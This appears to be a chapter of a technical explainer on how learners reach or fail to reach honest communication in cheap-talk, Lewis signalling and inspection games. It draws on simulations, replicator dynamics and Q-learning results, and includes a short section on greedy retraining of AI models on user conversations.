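The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.4 longer in this example. Three intervals would have lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages. Three become possible when the bias is below 1/12, and messages carry no information once it reaches 1/4.

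Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium has this form, in which the speaker in effect reports only the interval that contains the state. Lecture slides from Columbia University add that there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one. The one-interval equilibrium is babbling, in which the listener picks 0.5 whatever the message. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that these interval equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

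| Language, with a bias of 0.1 | Is it an equilibrium? | Listener's average loss | Speaker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full honesty | No | 0 | 0.010 |
| Two messages | Yes | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Babbling | Yes | 0.083 | 0.093 |

On average, the speaker would be better off under full honesty than in either equilibrium. Full honesty cannot be sustained, however, because in each state the speaker has an incentive to overstate.

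Simulations need a finite list of states, so full honesty can be an equilibrium even when the speaker has a small bias. If neighbouring states are g apart, the smallest lie moves the action up by g. When the bias is below g/2, this lie would overshoot the speaker's preferred action by more than the truth falls short of it. Full honesty is then an equilibrium, and a strict one if every message has its own state.

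### What evolution does to an honest language

Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, started populations with a fully honest language and tracked how it changed. There were three states (0, ½ and 1), each with its own word, and listeners chose one of five actions (0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1). Speakers and listeners each lost payoff in proportion to the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted. The twelve games differed in how much higher an action speakers wanted than listeners did. Misalignment, Γ, is the number of quarter-steps between the speaker's and listener's preferred actions, summed over the three states.

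In the main simulations, 100 speakers each met 100 listeners in every generation. Each member of the next generation learned from a parent on its own side, chosen at random but with fitter parents more likely to be picked. New speakers heard 100 examples of their parent's word choice for each state, and new listeners saw 100 examples of their parent's response to each word. One in a thousand new members instead received a random strategy.

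After 1,000 generations, speakers still tended to use all three words if Γ was below 2, two if it was between 2 and 4, and only one if it was higher. But the number of words did not depend only on this total. Krieger tested three games with Γ = 2, and two-word languages appeared in just one of them. In that game, speakers in state 0 wanted the action ½, so no speaker wanted the listener to choose 0, and the word for 0 lost its use.

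Honesty in the mildest games is less secure than the survival of three words suggests. When speakers in state 0 want the action ¼, the honest word leads to action 0 and the next word up leads to ½, which are equally far from what they want. Honesty is then an equilibrium but not a strict one, so speakers can drift into overstating without gaining or losing. The number of words in use is also an imperfect measure of information, since two words can come to mean the same thing.

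With more misalignment, the honest language breaks down through exaggeration and discounting. Speakers start to use the word for a strong state when they are in a weaker one, because listeners respond to it more generously. The word now covers both states, so listeners who respond less generously do better, and the word comes to mean something weaker. Speakers also start using words that once stood for weak states to ask for strong responses. Krieger counted how often words changed places in the ranking from weak to strong and found more changes when misalignment was greater.

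A high mutation rate keeps all three words in use but does not preserve honesty. When about half of the population draws a random language each generation, each word is about equally likely in every state. Speakers then use a word in its original sense a third of the time, the same rate as when everybody uses a single word for every state.

Krieger also tried adding a new word every 500 generations, which listeners at first took in the strongest possible sense. In the game that had favoured two words, two-word speakers still did best at a mutation rate of 0.5%. At 10%, speakers who used every available word did at least as well, because some listeners had not yet learned to discount the newer words. Krieger compares this with words such as "very" and "really", and with British football journalism, where players who gave 110 per cent were followed by players who gave 120, 130 and 140. Each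 new figure appeared around the time the previous one had become common. The parallels are only suggestive, since many other things also drive changes in language.

### Rare mutations favour the most informative equilibrium

All of Krieger's populations began with an honest language, so the results don't show whether a population that starts by babbling could ever stop. Veller and Hayward used a method whose result doesn't depend on the starting point. They assumed mutations so rare that each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over its population before the next one appears, and calculated how much time the populations spend in each state in the long run.

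The model has 100 speakers, 100 listeners and three states, 0, 1 and 2. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.5, half the distance between states. A language with one word for state 0 and another for states 1 and 2 is also an equilibrium, up to a bias of 0.75. In the long run, honesty dominates below a bias of 0.4, the two-word language between 0.4 and 1, and babbling above 1. This broadly supports Crawford and Sobel's informal argument that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium available, but there are exceptions near the thresholds. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the two-word language is more common than honesty, even though honesty is still an equilibrium. Between 0.75 and 1, speakers mostly use the two-word pattern, even though it is no longer an equilibrium.

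For example, suppose the bias is 0.6, everyone says A, and listeners choose 1. Nobody says B, so a listener who would respond to B with 1.5 does as well as the others, and that strategy has a 1% chance of spreading to the whole population by luck. If it does, speakers in states 1 and 2 gain by saying B. Listeners then learn that A means state 0 and respond to it with 0, which completes the two-word language. To return to babbling, speakers in state 0 would have to start saying B, which would raise their loss from 0.36 to 0.81.

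Full honesty can appear at this bias too, but it doesn't last. Suppose listeners drift into responding to a third word, C, with 2. Speakers in state 2 start using C, only speakers in state 1 still say B, and for a while each state has its own word. But a speaker in state 1 wants 1.6, and now gets 1 for saying B and 2 for saying C. Since 2 is closer, saying C spreads among speakers in state 1. Listeners then lower their response to C from 2 to 1.5, and the language has two meanings again.

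Krieger's results are therefore more consistent with those of Veller and Hayward than they seem. Krieger's populations started out honest and lost the distinctions that the incentives could not support, while Veller and Hayward's populations, which started out babbling, gained the ones that the incentives did support.

### Two Q-learners

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, put pairs of Q-learners in the same situation, with six states (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2), six messages and eleven actions. The learners' temperature fell steadily towards zero, so exploration eventually stopped. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 pairs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

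Starting from random estimates, nearly all pairs ended at or very close to an equilibrium and did better than babbling whenever a better equilibrium existed. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and tended to reach the second when the speaker was almost indifferent between the two. Slower cooling made them explore more and brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

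When the bias was below 0.1, the learners did worse than the incentives allowed. Full honesty is an equilibrium in this range, but they played it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the language that is the best available just above 0.1.

Early exploration may explain this. Suppose that speakers are honest 80% of the time and choose a message at random otherwise. A listener who accounts for this moves every response a fifth of the way towards the average state, responding to "0.8" with 0.74 and to "1.0" with 0.90. A speaker in state 0.8 with a bias of 0.05 wants 0.85, so they do better by saying "1.0". Without exploration, the same speaker would have told the truth. Once speakers in states 0.8 and 1.0 both say "1.0", listeners respond with 0.9, which is close enough to 0.85 that the speaker in state 0.8 can keep saying "1.0" after exploration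 ends.

Condorelli and Furlan note that human subjects, by contrast, usually communicate more in laboratory versions of the game than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

### Unused words and endless cycles

The two-message equilibrium from the worked example shows why exploration can both build up a language and wear it down. If play starts from babbling, with a bias of 0.1 and two words, and chance leads the listener to respond slightly lower to one word, speakers below 0.4 will prefer that word. If the listener and speakers then take turns adjusting, the boundary between the words moves from 0.4 to 0.35, 0.325 and so on towards 0.3, halving the remaining distance each time. So with two words, adjustment moves play away from babbling and towards the informative equilibrium.

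*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) uses repeated best responses of this kind to test whether an equilibrium is stable. Under some conditions, exactly one equilibrium passes. If speakers at the top of the scale also want more than the listener would give, that equilibrium has the largest possible number of different actions.

Speakers at the two-message equilibrium have no use for a third word until they explore. If they occasionally send every word in every state, the listener will hear the third word equally often from all states and respond with 0.5, which is exactly what a speaker in state 0.4 wants.

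The table shows what happens next if, in each round, all speakers switch to their best word and the listener then adjusts fully. Words A and B initially mean "low" and "high", and C is the unused word. The last column gives the share of the listener's loss under babbling that the language removes.

| Round | States that use A | States that use C | States that use B | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
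| Start | 0 to 0.30 | none | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.44 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.37 | 0.37 to 1 | 72% |
| 5 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 | 68% |
| 6 | none | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 | 66% |

Speakers in low states keep switching to the next word up, so that word comes to indicate a lower state. By the sixth round, speakers use A only to explore, so the listener comes to respond to it with 0.5. A then takes C's original role, and the cycle repeats.

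Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, prove that something like this is unavoidable for a Q-learning speaker whose listener always responds optimally to the speaker's current habits. If the bias is more than half the distance between states, and the speaker's temperature and rate of random messages settle at low but positive levels, the speaker never converges to any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. An equilibrium that leaves a word unused fails for the reason just given. One that uses several words for the same interval fails because the words do not remain synonyms. If the speaker happens to send one of them slightly more often in higher states, the listener responds to it with a higher action, which makes it still more attractive to the speaker in those states.

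In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in cycles. Speakers in the highest states shared one or more stable words. In lower states, the language was close to fully honest at any moment but kept changing, as speakers in each state learned to imitate those in higher states.

Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium, as they do in every round of the table. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, but more informative communication replaces it. The advantage depends on the listener adapting quickly as the speaker changes. In the worked example, a listener who is one round behind still avoids between 66% and 78% of the babbling loss. Calvano and colleagues show that their results hold if the listener also learns, as long as it learns much faster than the speaker. They suspect that a listener who learns more slowly would understand less,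 and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled down, while Calvano and colleagues' did not. The most likely reason is that exploration faded to nothing in Condorelli and Furlan's experiment, so random messages stopped giving unused words new meanings. Reducing exploration more slowly helped Condorelli and Furlan's pairs, but in Calvano and colleagues' simulations it lowered the speaker's final payoff when the speaker was biased. A designer who does not know whether the learners will settle or cycle cannot assume that more exploration will improve communication.

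### A small cost of lying

Speakers may also dislike lying for its own sake. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with older models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. A model in which the speaker can lie but is worse off for doing so falls between the two.

The weakest preference of this kind is a lexical one, which makes a speaker tell the truth whenever a lie would gain nothing. This rules out babbling, because if listeners ignore every message, no lie gains anything, so speakers tell the truth and listeners do better by listening. But once listeners believe what they hear, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 can reduce its loss from 0.01 to 0 by overstating, and the lexical preference no longer prevents the lie.

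Learning weakens it further, because an agent that learns only from payoffs cannot respond to a preference that never changes a payoff. If lying lowers the speaker's payoff very slightly, honest speakers have an advantage, but even a little random switching can overwhelm it.

A fixed penalty for any lie, large or small, restores full honesty if it is greater than b². In the example, b² is 0.01, about an eighth of the listener's loss under babbling. Doubling the bias would quadruple the penalty required.

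A penalty that grows with the size of the lie has a different effect. Suppose the speaker loses k times the square of the overstatement. Against a trusting listener, the best overstatement is b/(1 + k), which is smaller than b but never zero, because very small lies carry almost no penalty. A listener who expects this will discount each claim, and speakers will overstate by more to compensate. In equilibrium the overstatement is zero for the lowest state and rises towards b/k for higher ones. With k = 1 and a bias b of 0.1, most speakers claim a state almost 0.1 too high, and the listener, knowing this, works out the true one. The messages are literally false, but information is lost only near the top of the scale, where speakers run out of higher claims to make.

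Calvano and colleagues tried adding a small penalty for departing from each message's natural meaning and, separately, a share of naive listeners who took every message literally. The learners came to use messages with their natural meanings but otherwise behaved much as before.

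## Signalling when both sides want the same outcome

In the begging and cheap-talk games, honesty was hard to sustain because some senders gained by misleading the receiver. The standard test of whether learners develop informative signals without this incentive is a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. Sender and receiver always earn the same payoff, so deception never helps either of them, yet many learning processes still end with signals that carry little information.

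### The Lewis game

Suppose a troop of monkeys has lookouts and foragers. A lookout sees either an eagle or a leopard and gives one of two calls, A or B. A forager hears the call but can't see the predator. It then either hides in a bush, which protects it from eagles, or climbs a tree, which protects it from leopards. Both monkeys get a payoff of 1 if the forager responds correctly and 0 otherwise. The calls have no meaning at the start.

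If 80% of the predators are eagles, the possible pairs of strategies have these success rates:

| | Forager hides on A, climbs on B | Forager climbs on A, hides on B | Forager always hides | Forager always climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout calls A for eagles, B for leopards | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Lookout calls B for eagles, A for leopards | 0% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Lookout always calls A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
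| Lookout always calls B | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Lewis used the term "signalling systems" for the two strategy pairs that always succeed. They are the only strict equilibria, and therefore the only single states that attract the two-population replicator dynamics. Gradient-based learners also converge to a strict equilibrium if they start close enough, according to *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026). The same paper shows that the conditions theorists usually use to prove convergence from further away can fail even with two states and two signals.

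In the table, the pooling equilibria are the pairs in which the forager always hides and the lookout always gives the same call. As with babbling, neither side gains by changing alone, but here both still succeed 80% of the time.

### Why uneven odds make pooling persist

Suppose lookouts happen to be slightly more likely to give call A when they see a leopard than when they see an eagle. If the two predators are equally common, a forager who hears A should climb, because a leopard is the more likely threat. If 80% of predators are eagles, climbing is better only when lookouts are more than four times as likely to give A for a leopard as for an eagle. A slight pattern in the calls is then useless to foragers, and as long as they ignore it, lookouts have no reason to strengthen it.

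When the states are equally likely, the replicator dynamics take almost every starting population to a signalling system. When they are not, Skyrms reports simulations in which the pooling equilibria as a group have a substantial basin of attraction. No single pooling equilibrium is an attractor, since lookouts can shift from one useless pattern of calls to another without doing any worse.

A reduced version of the game shows how a population gets stuck. It comes from Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*. Lookouts either use A for eagles and B for leopards or do the reverse, and foragers either respond correctly to the first of these codes or always hide. Let x be the share of lookouts who use the first code and y the share of foragers who listen. Then

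x' = x(1 − x)y,

y' = y(1 − y)(x − 0.8).

Listening spreads only if more than 80% of lookouts use the first code. That code spreads as long as anyone listens, but more slowly as the number of listeners falls.

Suppose half of the lookouts use each code at the start. If 10% of foragers listen, the listeners die out by the time the first code has reached about 60% of lookouts, and the lookouts stop improving. If 20% listen, their share falls to 3%, but the first code passes 80% of lookouts before the listeners die out, and everybody ends up communicating. The threshold for the starting share of listeners is about 17.5%. With equal odds, any share above zero would have been enough.

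In Hofbauer and Huttegger's model, a state's weight depends on its importance as well as its probability. If escaping a leopard is worth four times as much as escaping an eagle, the two predators in the example have equal weight, and learners no longer get stuck in pooling. Learners are therefore most likely to never learn to communicate about things that are both rare and not especially important.

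### Partial pooling with three states

With three states, learners can get stuck even if all states are equally likely. Suppose the example also includes snakes, a third call, C, and a third response, standing upright. Lookouts give A for both eagles and leopards, and use B and C interchangeably for snakes. Foragers stand upright when they hear B or C, and sometimes hide and sometimes climb when they hear A. They always respond correctly to snakes and are right about half the time for eagles and leopards, so they succeed two-thirds of the time.

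B and C both signal a snake, so reserving B for leopards would allow perfect communication. But the lookout and the foragers would have to change together. If only the lookout changes, foragers who hear B will stand upright in front of a leopard, and if a forager changes first, it will climb when the danger is a snake. The existing arrangement is a partial pooling equilibrium, in which some signals are informative and others cover several states.

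Huttegger's *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007) showed that, except in one special case, partial and perfect communication both emerge with positive probability under selection. Christina Pawlowitsch independently established much the same result in 2008. In one of the equilibria she studied, all calls but one are synonyms for a single state, and the remaining call covers every other state. With n equally likely states, the success rate is 2/n, which falls to 2% when there are 100 states. Populations can still converge to equilibria of this kind.

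Neutral drift can break partial pooling, as Huttegger notes. If lookouts happen to stop using B for snakes, foragers' response to B no longer affects anyone's payoff and can drift towards climbing. Once foragers climb more often on hearing B than on hearing A, lookouts gain by calling B for leopards. The replicator equation has no drift, because it describes a population so large that chance averages out.

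### Mutation helps if receivers do enough of it

Hofbauer and Huttegger added mutation to the two-state game, with separate rates for senders (ε) and receivers (δ). Even a tiny mutation rate reduces the many pooling equilibria to one point. As Skyrms's book *Signals* explains, receivers who ignore signals exert no selection on senders, so only mutation affects the mix of senders, spreading them evenly over the possible strategies. The remaining question is whether the population returns to that point after a disturbance.

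Take a slightly larger version of the reduced game, in which foragers can listen for either code or always hide. Let p be the probability of the commoner predator. Let ξ be the amount by which the first code's share of lookouts exceeds one half, and η the share of foragers who listen for the first code minus the share who listen for the second. Close to the pooling point, and for low mutation rates,

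ξ' = η/4 − 2εξ,

η' = 4δξ/(2p − 1) − (p − ½)η.

The positive terms describe how lookouts and foragers encourage each other. If more foragers listen for the first code, more lookouts adopt it, and the reverse. The negative terms pull both groups back to pooling. Communication takes off if the product of the two encouraging coefficients exceeds the product of the two restraining ones, which simplifies to

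δ/ε > (2p − 1)².

Mutation therefore has opposite effects on the two sides. Mutation among foragers supplies a few listeners, and without them lookouts gain nothing from using a consistent code. But mutation among lookouts keeps restoring an even mixture of codes, which is useless to listeners. Raising both mutation rates by the same factor changes nothing, as long as both stay low.

In the full game, lookouts may also give the same call every time, and foragers may always climb. Hofbauer and Huttegger found that mutation then removes pooling only if

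δ/ε > 2(2p − 1)²/(1 − 2p + 2p²).

| Probability of the commoner state | Receiver mutation needed, as a multiple of sender mutation |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.06 |
| 90% | 1.56 |
| close to 100% | close to 2 |

If both sides mutate at the same rate, pooling disappears as long as the more common state has a probability below about 79%. The 80–20 example is just above that threshold. In the reduced game, equal rates eliminate pooling at any odds, so the result depends on which strategies mutants can try. In the full game, half of the mutant lookouts use the same call in every state, so foragers can't learn anything from their calls.

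Mutation is more effective against partial pooling. With three equally likely states of the world and similar mutation rates for senders and receivers, *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* finds, partly by proof and partly by numerical calculation, that only population states close to signalling systems remain stable.

However, low mutation rates cannot remove pooling if it is a strict equilibrium, and small penalties for sending or attending to signals can make it one. Skyrms gives an example with two states, in which the rarer one has a probability of one third. Sending signal A leaves the sender's payoff unchanged, sending signal B lowers it by 0.3, and attending to signals lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. If the sender uses B only in the rarer state and the receiver attends to the signals, each earns 0.9 on average. If the sender always uses A and the receiver ignores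 the signals and always picks the act that suits the more common state, each earns only 0.67. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the sender would lose 0.3 by sending a signal that the receiver ignores, and the receiver would lose 0.1 by attending to a signal that never varies.

Signal costs that differ between states can have the opposite effect. Suppose each signal is free in a different state and costs 0.3 in the other. Even if receivers ignore the signals, senders will use whichever one is free, which reveals the state. Pooling is then no longer an equilibrium, because receivers gain by responding to the signal. The reversed code, in which senders always use the costly signal, is still an attractor.

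### Reinforcement learning with fading exploration

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) studies a single sender and a single receiver who learn from their own successes. In the monkey example, the lookout has an urn for each predator, containing one ball for each call. The forager has an urn for each call, containing one ball for each response. Each draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and makes the call or response it names. If the forager responds correctly, each returns its ball and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise they only return the balls.

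Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that such learners are certain to end up with a signalling system when there are two equally likely states and two signals. Hu and colleagues proved that in larger games the expected success rate never falls on average and eventually settles, but not necessarily at its maximum. Learners may settle on a language in which one state has several signals, or one signal covers several states, as long as no state–signal link is part of both patterns. Every language of this kind has a positive probability of emerging, including the partial pooling in the monkey example.

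These learners never rule out an action, because no ball ever leaves an urn, but they explore less as successful balls accumulate. To make B the call for leopards, the lookout has to draw B on seeing a leopard, and in the same round the forager has to draw "climb" on hearing B. After n rounds, the probability of each draw is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the probability of both is roughly proportional to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all future rounds is finite, so the learners can expect only a limited number of such rounds, and each has less influence than the one before.

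Learners do better if they can weaken old habits. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes Jeffrey Barrett's work on two changes to the urn model, one that penalises unsuccessful associations and one that makes learners forget. Both greatly increased the chance of perfect signalling and guaranteed it for some settings.

Continued exploration can also cause problems, though. Calvano and colleagues found that even when sender and receiver have the same interests, exploration and adaptation to rewards can prevent Q-learners from converging to full communication. A learner needs to explore enough early on to find a good language, and little enough later to use it reliably.

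### How small populations escape

Mutation sometimes fails to move an infinite population out of babbling, as in Veller and Hayward's model, but chance can do so in a finite one. If all foragers hide whatever they hear, the share of lookouts using each code drifts. Once one code passes 80%, a forager who starts listening for it does better than the others, and listening spreads. Leaving a signalling system is much harder, because a lone mutant miscommunicates with everyone else.

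In the earlier result from Fox and colleagues, states are equally likely, and rare mutation keeps imitators within efficient languages in the long run, though a population can still change from one efficient language to another. Before that work, Pawlowitsch found that selection in finite populations favours efficient languages when communication affects fitness only slightly.

These results describe very long periods and don't limit how long a population might take to first escape a pooling equilibrium. The wait is longer if mutations are rarer. It is also longer in a larger population, because chance moves the shares more slowly. A population could therefore stay in a pooling equilibrium for as long as anyone observes it, even if the fraction of time it spends there in the long run is close to zero.

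### An AI model that learns from its users

A similar problem can arise when developers retrain an AI model on its conversations with users. A user knows what they want, as the lookout knows which predator is coming, but the model sees only the prompt. If the model treats every prompt as the usual request, users with an unusual request gain nothing by wording it differently. The conversations then provide no evidence that wording indicates what a user wants.

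*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of this process in which users and the AI have the same aims. Users adapt strategically to the current AI, and their prompts reveal only part of what they intend. Retraining is "greedy", meaning it favours whatever looks best in the existing data and does not try alternatives that might turn out better.

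In one model, the system can settle on a poor outcome because it explores too little, and this happens with positive probability in every instance of the model. For example, suppose one answer to a prompt satisfies 80% of users and another satisfies 60%. The developer tries each on ten users and then chooses greedily, always using the answer with the better record. By bad luck, the better answer satisfies five users and the other satisfies six, so the developer uses the worse answer. Its record settles near 60%, while the better answer's record stays at 50% because no user sees it again.

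Retraining sometimes leads to a strictly worse outcome than the starting point. Banihashem and colleagues call this model deterioration and show that it isn't limited to a few exceptional cases. This is surprising when both sides share the same aims. In the Lewis game, their shared payoff can never fall if they take turns and each changes only to a strategy that is actually better against the other's current one. It can fall only if both change at once or one misjudges which strategy is better. Greedy retraining makes misjudgement likely because the data contain little information about answers the model rarely gives, and because users may behave differently once the model changes.

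One possible remedy comes from a different model of retraining. *NOVA* (2026) examines whether a system that repeatedly trains on its own accepted outputs will keep producing rare outputs whose value nobody has yet recognised. Without a tie to a fixed base distribution, reinforcing accepted outputs can make the others so improbable that the system may never produce them, even if they had a positive probability at first. If every round of retraining keeps that tie, the rare outputs continue to appear. The theorem guarantees only that they appear, so users would still have to notice them and adapt their prompts.

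Hofbauer and Huttegger's condition gives a reason to add exploration on the model's side. Users already vary their prompts a great deal, while a greedily retrained model varies its answers very little. In Hofbauer and Huttegger's game, this corresponds to a low ratio of receiver to sender mutation, which is when pooling survives. More varied answers would help in that case, unlike more varied prompts, but some users would get worse answers while the model learns.

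## Honest reports under random audits

The Lewis game always has an informative equilibrium, though learners may miss it. An honest equilibrium may not exist when a taxpayer files a return or a plant declares its stock of nuclear material, because either can gain by lying if nobody checks, and checking costs money. Economists call these situations inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys them, including models in which the inspected party can falsify the data that the inspector relies on. In the simplest inspection game, honesty is an equilibrium only if somebody fixes the audit rate in advance.

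### The only equilibrium

A reporter either lies or tells the truth, and an auditor decides at the same time whether to check. A reporter who lies gains 1 if the auditor doesn't check and loses 3 if the auditor does. Checking lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and catching a lie raises it by 4.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter lies | reporter −3, auditor +3 | reporter +1, auditor 0 |
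| Reporter is honest | reporter 0, auditor −1 | reporter 0, auditor 0 |

In every cell, one of the two players would gain by switching. If all reports are honest, audits only waste money, so the auditor stops. The reporter then gains 1 by lying, and this starts the cycle of lying and checking described in the first section.

Both sides therefore randomise in the only equilibrium. Let x be the probability of a lie and y the probability of an audit. A lie earns (1 − y) − 3y = 1 − 4y on average, and an audit earns 4x − 1. Both payoffs must equal zero, or one side would stop randomising, so 25% of reports are lies and the auditor checks 25% of reports.

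Honesty fails much faster here than in the first section's drift example, where only chance could reduce the number of punishers. In an honest population, each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, so the payoffs push the audit rate down.

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, as in the hybrid equilibrium of the begging game, which has the same structure. If the loss from a caught lie rises from 3 to 9, the audit rate falls to 10%, but 25% of reports are still lies. Lowering the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.4 does reduce lying, to 10% of reports. The first result, that harsher penalties leave the crime rate unchanged, is the paradox in the title of Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025).

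### Why learners go round in circles

Now let x be the share of reporters who lie and y the share of auditors who check. The replicator dynamics are

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 4y),

y' = y(1 − y)(4x − 1).

Write u and v for small deviations of x and y from 25%. Close to the equilibrium, the equations reduce to

u' = −0.75v,

v' = 0.75u.

The eigenvalues of this system are 0.75i and −0.75i. A small disturbance would grow if their real part were positive and shrink if it were negative. Because it is zero, the disturbance circles the equilibrium at a constant distance and returns to where it started after about 8.4 units of time.

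Larger disturbances also follow closed loops, because x(1 − x)³y(1 − y)³ stays constant along a path. From a start at 50% lies and 25% audits, both rates swing between 8% and 50%. Starting close to honesty makes the swings larger. From 1% lies and 1% audits, lying later peaks at 90%.

Over a full loop, the rates of lying and auditing each average exactly 25%, so long-run averages are the same for a population at the equilibrium and one that swings widely around it. Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations also show that the loops change shape but stay closed when one side learns faster. This will matter again for debate between AI systems.

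### Finite steps push outwards, random switching pulls inwards

The loops close only if learning is perfectly smooth. Suppose both sides use multiplicative weights with a step size of δ and update at the same time. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by

√(1 + 0.5625δ²),

which is greater than 1 for any δ. When δ is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.28% per step. A circuit takes about 84 steps, so each one is about 27% wider than the last. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never stop it.

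Learners also spiral outwards when they start far from the equilibrium, at least under the exponential form of the rule. If we plot the log-odds of lying and auditing, ln(x/(1 − x)) and ln(y/(1 − y)), the replicator loops are convex curves. Each step follows the tangent to the loop at its starting point, so it lands outside the loop.

The audit game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Suppose the reporter also received 1 for every audit and the auditor lost 1 for every lie. The two payoffs would then add up to zero, and neither player's choices would change, because each player's added gain or loss depends only on what the other does. Results about zero-sum games therefore apply. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights moves towards the boundary in such games, where at least one player is almost certain to choose a particular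 action, even if both players randomise in equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves convergence to the boundary for a stochastic version of the rule.

Play can look honest for a long time near the boundary. Suppose lying has fallen to one report in a million and audits have almost stopped. With a step size of 0.1, lying takes about 90 steps to climb back to 1% of reports, but only about 35 more to reach 25%. Anyone who watched only the first 90 steps would conclude that the reporters had learned to be honest.

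Random switching has the opposite effect, as in matching pennies. At a small switching rate m, the equations become

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 4y) + m(1 − 2x),

y' = y(1 − y)(4x − 1) + m(1 − 2y).

The resting point moves slightly, to about 25% − (2/3)m for lies and 25% + (2/3)m for audits. The eigenvalues there have a real part of about −(10/3)m, so nearby paths spiral inwards. At m = 0.01, the population approaches a state with 24.3% lies and 25.7% audits, and its distance from that state shrinks by about a quarter with each circuit. The Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test, rules out closed orbits, so the population approaches this state from every starting point.

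Damping can be very slow. At m = 0.001, the distance takes about 25 circuits to halve. Bauer and colleagues warn that field researchers who measure over a short period may mistake such a path for a true cycle.

When learners take finite steps and also switch at random, the steps widen the spiral at a rate of about 0.28δ per unit of time, and the switching narrows it at (10/3)m. Near the equilibrium, the spiral narrows overall if m is above about 0.084δ. With steps of 0.1, a switching rate of 0.01 is enough, but 0.005 is not. The learners don't become honest in either case, because switching can at best hold the rate of lies near a quarter.

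### What holds for mixed equilibria in general

As the first section noted, when populations are separate, only strict equilibria are attracting points of the replicator dynamics. Bauer and colleagues explain the proof for mixtures that use every strategy, like the one in the audit game. Under a suitable measure of volume, a region of starting points keeps its volume as the populations evolve, so it can't shrink to a single point.

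Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, extended the result, for learning in small steps, to a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader", which includes multiplicative weights. These learners add up the payoff each action would have earned so far, then choose the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that stops them from committing to one action too early.

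Noise is another reason learners may drift away from the equilibrium. Even near the equilibrium, an auditor sees either a caught lie or a wasted audit, not the average of the two, so each observation shifts the auditor's estimates by a sizeable amount. Giannou and colleagues use this to prove that learners can't be relied on to stay near a mixed equilibrium, whatever their step size.

Some of Giannou and colleagues' learners explore, but this doesn't conflict with the damping effect of switching, because their exploration shrinks to zero and they correct their payoff estimates for it. In the audit game, even constant exploration doesn't damp the cycle if it leaves the learner's underlying strategy unchanged. Suppose both sides act at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow probabilities that only payoffs can change. Under the replicator equation, those probabilities still move in closed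 loops. Switching damps the cycle because it pulls the probabilities themselves towards the middle, as Q-learning does at a fixed temperature.

Weak mutation can't stabilise every mixed equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two players who earn 1 each if they make the same choice and nothing otherwise. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, but any small lead for one option grows, and weak mutation can't reverse that. Very strong mutation leaves a single attracting state in any game, but at high enough rates this state is close to the mixture that mutation would produce by itself.

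If no single point attracts the learners, a larger set may. Researchers look for such sets by drawing a preference graph, with a node for each combination of pure strategies and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes in which the arrows lead from any node to any other but never out of the group. In the audit game, the arrows run in a ring:

1. The reporter is honest and the auditor doesn't check.
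2. The reporter lies and the auditor doesn't check.
3. The reporter lies and the auditor checks.
4. The reporter is honest and the auditor checks, which leads back to the first combination.

All four nodes therefore form one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Shames (2024) prove in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that every zero-sum game has exactly one attractor and that the preference graph determines it. In the audit game, the attractor is the entire range of possible behaviour, from no lies to all lies and from no audits to constant audits. Harsher penalties wouldn't shrink it, because they don't change the graph's arrows.

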